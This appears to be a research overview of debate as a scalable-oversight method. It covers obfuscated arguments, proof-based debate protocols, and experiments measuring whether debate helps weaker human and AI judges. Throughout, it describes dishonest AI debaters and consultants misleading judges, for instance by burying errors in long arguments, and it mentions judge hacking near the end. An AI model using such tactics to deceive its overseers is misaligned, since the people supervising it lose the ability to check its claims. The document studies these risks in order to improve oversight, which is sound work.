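No judge would accept irrelevant claims as evidence, so the dishonest debater in the physics debates chose subclaims that sounded like something an honest debater would say. Each would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. After many such choices, the dishonest debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

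### Why the judge cannot tell

If the judge rejected any long argument that the opponent says must contain an error somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat a correct argument by saying the same thing. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Checking a few steps rarely helps, because almost every step of the flawed argument is correct too.

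The honest physics arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew up two for comparison, and each had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final statement in these two arguments was whether it was practically certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

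They did not think the prime number example would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob could explain that testing whether a number has factors is much easier than finding them, so his failure to find any is no evidence for Alice. The physics debaters had no such explanation. A commenter suggested that an honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that the debater's reasons for suspecting it might be impossible to justify to a judge. After working through many physics problems, someone may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, without being able to say why.

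Experts can be right to feel 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Their reasons may consist of concepts and habits learned from experience, while the argument they have to attack has a completely different structure.

There is little evidence about how common this is. When asked, the researchers said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments. They also found obfuscated arguments in debates without a fixed structure, but it was less clear how much these helped a dishonest debater, because so many easier tricks were available.

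Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if a random search would probably find any error in it. The argument must be short enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors could make its conclusion false. They had hoped that debate could establish conclusions whose full arguments were exponentially long, but came to think that debaters with realistic computing power could establish only conclusions whose arguments the debaters could write out in full for a judge to check using some random choices. This limit is close to NP, the class that Demski's version of debate was meant to reach.

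### Finding a defeater for a whole argument

Demski's version of debate does not require a tree of subclaims, but someone still has to find the defeater. If Alice says that the number RSA-2048 is prime, either of its factors is a defeater. The factor fits on a page, the judge can check it with one division on a computer, and Alice has no good reply. This example fully satisfies Demski's assumption about bad arguments, but Bob can't use the defeater because he can't find either factor.

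*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* acknowledges that whether to call out a lie depends on how hard the lie is to find and how easily the judge will recognise the explanation. Under Demski's rules, an obfuscated objection that Bob has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of refuting is worth almost a full point to Alice. Zero-sum scoring gives Bob a reason to keep trying, but the scoring rules cannot make the flaw any easier to find, so he may still fail.

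Demski's rules do help Bob by letting him attack Alice's conclusion without finding her mistake, for example by showing the judge the result of a test for factors. In a physics debate, he might point out that Alice's answer would create energy from nothing. He might never get to use such an argument in a debate that always moves down into Alice's subclaims. But Alice can do the same when Bob is right, just as the debater with a supposed proof that 2+2 is 5 could reject a correct proof without naming a faulty step. The judge then has to weigh two arguments for opposite conclusions. Bob must still find something that shows the judge Alice is wrong, and a physicist's hunch may not be enough.

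### Writing out the whole argument

Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, so each could quote the other's contradictions and unsupported statements. The researchers agreed this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved what debate can achieve under this restriction in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024).

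Suppose Alice drafts a long legal contract and writes out every step of her argument that it is correct, in enough detail for a person to check each one. Bob predicts what a human would say about each step and names one he thinks is wrong. The judge decides the debate by looking only at that step. If the written argument has T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, because any error in the opponent's argument must be in a written step that the honest side can check.

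Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covered questions on which people disagree. If Alice says that three quarters of people would find a certain study flawed, Bob can challenge this figure, and the developers can ask a sample of people. This works only if small errors in such figures don't change the conclusion much. It would work for a conclusion based on the average of many answers, but not for one that depends on whether an odd or even number of people said yes, since changing a single answer would reverse it.

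The method fails when nobody can write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short in a form another AI system could check, but far too long for the first system to write out in steps a person could check. The debaters would then have to split the argument into subproblems and expand only part of it, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

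### Making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, goes back to splitting claims, but Bob no longer has to say which subclaim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Alice splits her claim, and Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They split that subclaim the same way, and at the end the judge's answer shows how far off Bob was.

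Suppose Alice's false claim rests on 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says he is too pessimistic. If the judge checks it immediately, she gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points the other 1%, so on average she gains nothing. Because she has hidden the error from herself, she can't show that Bob's doubts are mistaken.

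Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. If all 100 subclaims are true, he can give each a 99% chance of being true and insist that exactly one is false. His verdict on the main claim is then completely wrong, but none of his estimates is off by more than one percentage point, so Alice can prove very little against him. To prevent this, she must split her claim so that small errors in these probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion. If she can't, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject such arguments than to accept false ones.

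The results also hold only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its construction of him requires knowing the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find him. The upper limit on how much computation he needs contains the factor 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected a mistake in the original version's main theorem, then designed another protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen.

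### A debate about how fragile the argument is

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 gives Bob a simple strategy that works on every question the protocol covers, whatever Alice does. It has the following steps:

1. Alice gives her answer to a yes-or-no question.
2. She splits the question into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. A rule that everyone accepted in advance combines these into an answer, which must match hers.
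3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to some than to others. Alice now has to defend what she said about that subclaim by splitting it in the same way.
5. After a fixed number of splits, the judge checks the last subclaim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

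Suppose the question is whether a statistical assumption is justified, and people will accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says 66 of them qualify. If the correct answer is no, at most 49 qualify, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones she is wrong about, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding one.

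Now suppose Alice says only 50 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper would reverse the majority, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. Alice's argument is too sensitive, so the rules let Bob win without looking at any papers.

The general definition of sensitivity also covers rules other than a majority vote. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. In every set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity. When the majority is 66 papers out of 99, every set that reverses it includes at least 17 of the 66, so Bob can give each of these 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

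Bob uses the weights from the definition to choose a subclaim, picking each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total, ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her mistakes form one of the sets that reverse it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a mistake. The table shows how this changes with the number of supporting papers Alice claims.

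| Papers claimed in support, out of 99 | Mistakes needed to reverse the majority | Sensitivity ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption, she is right about the majority but isn't allowed to argue for it this way. If she exaggerates and claims 66, 16 of those claims are false, and Bob has a 24% chance of picking one. Li and colleagues consider the limit reasonable. They think that when each piece of evidence depends on imprecise human judgement, people should distrust an argument that a single mistake could overturn.

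### Five levels of papers

Whether a paper is sound may itself depend on many smaller questions, so the debate continues. Each time Alice splits a false claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another claim that she is wrong about. After d splits, he catches her with probability at least

```
1 / ρᵈ
```

If the limit is 4 and Alice splits five times, the chance of catching her in one debate is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If each split has 99 subclaims, the full tree ends in 99⁵ claims, about 9.5 billion, so finding a single false one by picking at random would be impractical. With the protocol, about 4,700 debates are enough to catch Alice at least once with 99% probability, and the judge checks one final claim in each.

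With these repetitions, an honest Bob is overwhelmingly likely to win against a false claim, though he will usually lose a single debate of this depth. An honest Alice wins every time if she knows the right answers to her subclaims and can find splits that stay within the limit. Because neither side can do better than its honest strategy, training should be more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to keep adapting to Alice.

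The calculation assumes that the judge's answers are correct. If the judge got 1% of the final claims wrong, an honest Alice would lose 1% of single debates, and a dishonest one might lose only 1.1%. Developers would struggle to detect this difference, let alone train on it. The judge must also be able to see that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would give a correct answer to the claim above them.

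For arguments that need every step to be correct, the protocol saves no work. If a claim depends on 99 subclaims that must all be true, its sensitivity is 99. A proof that splits in two ten times has 1,024 steps and a sensitivity of 2 at each split, so Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single false step. Bob does far better in the adding example because he can do the sums himself and trace the error, but the protocol is meant for cases where he can't.

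### Why no protocol in this framework can do better

Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules can improve this chance of catching Alice by much. Their proof treats human judgement as a black box, so a protocol can use a person's judgement on a question but not information about how the person reached it. The proof also assumes that Bob is honest and helps the judge, and that the two of them can see the whole tree, talk to Alice as much as they like, and choose what to ask next based on earlier answers.

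Even this much help isn't enough in the example of the papers. Suppose Bob and the judge can check only one of Alice's 66 papers. However they choose it, there is some set of 17 papers that has at most a 26% chance of including it. If those 17 are the bad ones, the majority disappears, and Bob and the judge have at most a 26% chance of noticing. Bob's random choice already achieves 26%, so no method of checking one paper can guarantee a higher chance.

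The same reasoning applies at every level of the tree. Suppose that each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that the questions at the ends of the branches are all different. Then for any method that asks at most m of these questions, there is another possible set of human answers that reverses the correct conclusion, and the method's chance of accepting Alice's claim differs between the two cases by at most

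```
m / ρᵈ
```

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, Bob and the judge need at least 820 answers to reach the right conclusion 90% of the time in both cases. The number of answers the protocol uses grows the same way, apart from the extra repetitions needed for greater certainty.

This count includes the answers that Bob works out by predicting what a person would say, so the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may check only one step. In that protocol, Bob has already checked all the other steps, which he could not do for a tree of 9.5 billion claims.

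Protocols can sometimes do better if they have more than a black box. One theorem shows that a single untrusted system can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but its methods require an exact description of the computation. Applying them here would require something like the program code for human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help, or whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

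*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies what is possible with one AI system and no opponent. If the final result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change, a checker can verify it by spot-checking some of them. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify them all. The paper's protocols for robust results require a complete description of the procedure in advance, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol Alice can make up her splits as the debate goes on. But the results still raise the question of how much the opponent contributes in Li and colleagues' protocol. The protection there comes mainly from requiring Alice to give a robust argument. Bob measures the argument's sensitivity and makes a weighted random choice, and neither requires any insight into where Alice went wrong.

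Chen and colleagues also found that one question to the black box can be enough if its answers follow a simple algebraic formula. A database can be rewritten so that its answers follow such a formula, but nobody has one for human judgement.

### What this means for debates without a tree

The lower bound applies to questions whose answers depend on many separate human judgements in a known way, whether or not the debaters mention the tree. The proof lets Bob and the judge discuss anything with Alice, so it also covers a conversation in which Bob attacks her argument as a whole. If Bob and the judge can learn the judgements only by asking for them, they still need about ρᵈ answers, even under Demski's rules.

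The lower bound doesn't apply to a question without such a tree, because there is no ρ or d to calculate. The kitten example is probably like this, since the person weighs a few considerations and no agreed rule turns thousands of smaller judgements into a decision. Debate might settle such a question easily or fail completely, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either.

Even when a question does have a tree, the debaters may know how its parts are connected. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of the smaller numbers above 1 divides it. If Bob and the judge knew nothing about arithmetic, they would have to treat each possible factor as a separate question and could never check enough of them. But the answers all follow from the same laws of arithmetic, so a quick test can show that some factor exists. The lower bound doesn't apply to a debater who can use such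 connections. Demski's version of debate allows any explanation of these connections that the judge can follow, but Demski doesn't estimate how often debaters would find one.

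## Do debates help weaker judges reach the right answer?

Demski's case for debate depends on how often debaters find an explanation of a flaw and how often the judge understands it. Theory cannot settle either question. Researchers have investigated both by staging debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right. In most of these experiments, the judge reads whole arguments and nobody builds a tree of subquestions, so the results are directly relevant to debate without factored cognition. Many of the experiments used people as debaters, or AI models without debate training.

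### Consultancy as a comparison

Judges' accuracy after a debate counts in favour of debate only if they would have done worse with a single adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed and the judge can ask questions. The consultant was assigned the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. The paper presents this as a worst case of training from human feedback, where a system may learn to convince people who cannot check its claims.

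Assigning the answers makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time if the answer were assigned, but 70% of the time if the consultant chose its own answer and was right 70% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy with assigned answers and still be no better than asking a good model for its answer. Some later experiments instead use open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it chose.

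### Questions about stories

The early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), each judge had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some judges also saw a short argument for each of two answers, along with supporting quotations. The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a rebuttal to each argument, allowed up to five minutes, and again found no benefit. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals, differences that could be due to chance.

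Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge. Their debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, could read it and quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges now did better after debates than after consultancies, but debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between AI models clearly helped judges reach the right answer. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges were right in these experiments.

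| Year | Who argued | Who judged | Judge could read the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People | People | Yes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| 2023 | People | People | No | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | No | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | AI models | People | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | AI models | AI models | No | 48% | 54% | 76% |

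Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different skill. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were better. Judges were less accurate when consultants were better, because skill helped consultants who defended a wrong answer more than those who defended the right one. These results support the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for debates about a text that both debaters can quote.

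### Why a hidden text makes judging easier

One question in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues was about an alien ship that has captured some humans. The right answer was that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. A judge who cannot read the story cannot confirm a debater's claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But a debater can quote the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." The judge can learn from this without trusting either debater, because the quotation is genuine. The pixels in the experiment with handwritten digits were also genuine.

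A judge who has read none of the source text will learn something from almost any quotation, so some of the improvement may come from receiving evidence rather than from hearing arguments tested. The 2022 results fit this explanation, since quotations helped judges who were short of time but arguments did not.

But quotations cannot explain all of debate's advantage over consultancy. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than pairs of human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater wants to show the judge that evidence.

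People checking a program or a proof can usually see all of it, and the difficulty is understanding it, so an opponent who reveals a missing passage helps little. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to such tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the 2024 study covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* adds that, without hidden information, debate was little better than having the judge answer directly, and could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

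### Programs and puzzles in full view

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used proposer-critic debate, which works as follows:

1. The proposer answers the question.
2. The critic reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees with it.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches.
4. The judge decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

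The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, where the proposer answers the same question and defends its answer without a critic. The questions were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The researchers could score every answer automatically, by running tests on the program or comparing the grid with the solution.

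The critic's freedom to agree resembles the right to concede in Demski's rules. Under the instructions for the programming problems, the proposer and critic would both win if the answer was right and the critic accepted it. But no model actually received a reward or a penalty.

Elasky and colleagues did not use simple accuracy, because a judge who approves everything looks good when most answers are right. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

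```
F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)
```

where a is how often the judge gave that verdict rightly, b is how often the judge gave it wrongly, and c is how often the judge should have given it but did not. The judge's score, called macro-F1, is the average of the two. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100. The judge is 75% accurate, but F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the score is only 0.43.

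Debate raised this score for three of the five pairs of models. The table gives the gain over consultancy in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some of its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
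| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes for the last two pairs could be due to chance, although the experiment would probably have detected a gain of more than about five points.

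Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers. With the Gemini models, the judge approved a wrong answer on 18.3% of all puzzles after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. The rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Claude pair and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair. Judges did not reject more right answers. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because systems learn from the wrong answers that judges approve.

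Adding a second consultant was not enough to produce these gains. On programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges two consultants, who worked separately and each defended their own answer. The larger pair did about as well as with one consultant, and the smaller pair did worse.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's objection rather than just report it as an opinion.

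One programming problem illustrates both conditions. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. With three points the total must be at least 5, but the proposer's program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples that came with the problem and one easy case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried an input nobody had mentioned, saw the program fail, and rejected it.

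In another case, a program printed 4 for the input 0, although the right output was 1. The critic named this input and warned that the program would get it wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table of inputs and outputs in which the program had a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence. Demski's assumption about bad arguments holds in this example, since the flaw has a one-line explanation that anyone could test. The debate still failed because the judge did not check the critic's claim against the program.

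Debate failed on two of the five pairs. In both, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage cannot explain the two failures. Alone, they solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but as checkers they were right 76% to 91% of the time.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held on three pairs and both failed on the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. An AI model also read the transcripts to measure how often judges checked, and no person has yet reviewed its classifications.

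A further test supports the condition about the critic. Elasky and colleagues kept the larger Qwen pair's debates but changed the judge, using a stronger model, simpler instructions, or both. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for an input that made the program fail. Some judges responded by inventing bugs in programs that both debaters had correctly accepted.

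| Judge and instructions | Score after consultancy | Score after debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The score after debate hardly changes. The gain from debate shrinks because a better judge, or one with better instructions, needs less help. The last gain in the table could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain for the original judge.

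On the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's score also ended up within three points of the critic's own. In effect, the judge learned only what the critic knew. Developers who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly, without a debate. They need a judge because a critic might lie, but no critic in this experiment had a reason to lie.

### What the replies add

Elasky and colleagues also tested the judges without any speeches, showing them only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening assessment. Removing the speeches changed the verdict on 1 of 120 puzzles for the Gemini pair, 7 of 119 for the Claude pair, and 36 of 976 programming problems for the larger Qwen pair. The scores were statistically the same, so a single criticism was as useful as a full debate. It was also cheaper, at about $0.76 per puzzle for the Claude models compared with $1.55 for a full debate.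 In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges of trained debaters were likewise as accurate after one turn as after two.

This seems to be a problem for debate based on defeaters. In the kitten example, a judge who heard the worry about moving house but not the reply about Sally would reject the kitten. If replies make no difference, chains of defeaters would seem not to help the judge.

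But the debates in this experiment contained few such chains, because the critics were honest, usually right and able to say "I agree". In the three successful pairs, critics objected to a right answer in only 0.8%, 1.7% and 3.5% of cases. A reply could have saved a right answer from a false defeater only in those cases. The critics more often made the opposite mistake, agreeing with a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of cases. Neither debater then had a reason to bring up the flaw, however long they talked.

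Replies did not always work when they were needed, either. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step, and concluded that the program failed. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace. It could not have conceded even if it had noticed the mistake, because debaters in this experiment had to keep the position they started with. Under Demski's rules, the critic would have lost two points for being refuted, and a critic trained under those rules might have learned to check its trace first. Elasky and colleagues limit their finding to verdicts on debates between models they did not train, and leave open whether replies help during training.

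Replies may help human judges more. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the human debates where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after changing their mind, before anyone could respond to the argument that had persuaded them. They propose requiring one more round in both situations. They do not report how often judges stopped early and were right, so this evidence is only suggestive.

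Arguments that take a long chain of defeaters to resolve therefore remain untested. A proper test would use questions where both the first objection and the first reply to it are often convincing but wrong. The existing results give no reason to think current models could follow such a chain as judges, since the weaker ones did not reliably check even a single objection.

### Judges who start with mistaken beliefs

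A judge can test a program by working through it, but for most factual claims the judge has only prior beliefs and the debaters' word to rely on. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one example, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false claim is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

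Each participant first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft had been developed. They then chose between the two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 100 words per turn, and chose again. In this debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and no software marked either claim as genuine.

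Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen corrected a mistake and eighteen gave up a right answer. Yet their average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 for those who read a debate.

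These results, from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, are good evidence that reading a debate moved more people towards the right answer than away from it. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The people who read debates started below 50% accuracy, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points above the consultancy group, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached when debaters could quote a story the judges couldn't see.

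The AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows their accuracy before and after a debate when nobody had told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the relevant facts, so they had little to learn from a debate, and it could still mislead them. To imitate mistaken people, the researchers instructed the models to hold a false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. They also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so it is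 hard to know whether these figures measure how persuasive the debates were or how each model resolved the conflicting instructions.

Participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) judged claims about COVID-19, on which many people have firm opinions. Some held mainstream scientific views and others were sceptical of them. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, over 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

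The group that benefited most differed between the two experiments. On COVID-19, people with mainstream views benefited most, while sceptics changed their minds in much the same way with either method. On the unfamiliar technologies, people who started with a false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% for the others. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. If the difference between the experiments is real, it may reflect how firmly people held their beliefs. Someone who has just guessed that supersonic aircraft never existed has little attachment to the guess, whereas someone who has doubted official advice about COVID-19 for years may discount whatever the other side presents.

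### As the gap widens

Debate is supposed to let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves, so how well it works as the gap grows matters more than how well it works today. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, tried to measure this, as Elasky and colleagues describe. It used four games: a debate, the hidden-identity game Mafia, a search for backdoors in computer code, and a war game. It rated each player's strength using Elo, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven.

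In all four games, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate at any given capability gap between the two. This is encouraging for debate compared with the other methods, but the games differ in many ways besides the method of oversight, and even the best of the four methods can fail most of the time when the gap is wide.

The result need not conflict with the finding that debate helps most when the critic is much better than the judge, because a judge's gain over consultancy is different from its chance of being right. A wider gap in ability gives the critic more to teach but makes it harder for the judge to learn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate may work best at a moderate gap. Small models such as Gemma were too weak to evaluate the arguments, and Claude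 Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they improved even though they probably knew the least about the topics. The researchers call the suggestion tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. Elasky and colleagues narrowed the gap by giving the larger Qwen pair's debates to a stronger judge. The gain from debate shrank, as expected if debate works best at a moderate gap, but they did not try those debates on a much weaker judge.

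### Questions with known answers

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge, so they choose questions that people or computers can already settle. But developers would use debate for questions that nobody can settle by other means. Success on questions with known answers is evidence about these harder cases only if debaters find flaws, and judges recognise them, in roughly the same way when no answer key exists.

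The answer keys are sometimes wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 1,140 tasks from a widely used programming test and found possible faults in 646 of them. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked all three as wrong. In earlier experiments with these tasks, judges seemed to approve 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute the increase to the faulty tasks.

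Scoring by the final answer also does not measure how the debaters reached it. In a trial on math problems, a proposer found the right number by assuming, without proof, that a certain sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted this step without checking it, and the answer counted as correct. By Demski's standard, the critic failed because it let a bad argument pass.

No debater in these experiments was much better than a capable person at the task. The only advantage of the debaters who quoted from stories was that they had read the stories, and a judge with the story and enough time could have answered the questions alone. In the experiments with programs and puzzles, the debaters were stronger than the judges but still failed on at least a quarter of the problems. Nobody tested a debater whose reasoning would take a person months to follow, or set out to test obfuscated arguments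 like those in the physics debates.

The debaters were not especially good liars either. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant for Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, because its lies were clumsy enough to give it away. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues warn that some dishonest strategies may defeat any honest opponent, and that their debaters may not have found them. Finding out would require putting much more pressure on debaters to win.

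## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method for AI systems, but few of the AI debaters in experiments on judges' accuracy had been trained to win. Such training could make debaters better at finding real flaws, but it could also teach them judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

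### An equilibrium that training may miss

Proofs about debate usually describe an equilibrium, but training has to reach it from the debaters' initial strategies. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones slightly more likely. After many such steps, the model may stop improving because no small change increases its reward, even if a very different strategy would.

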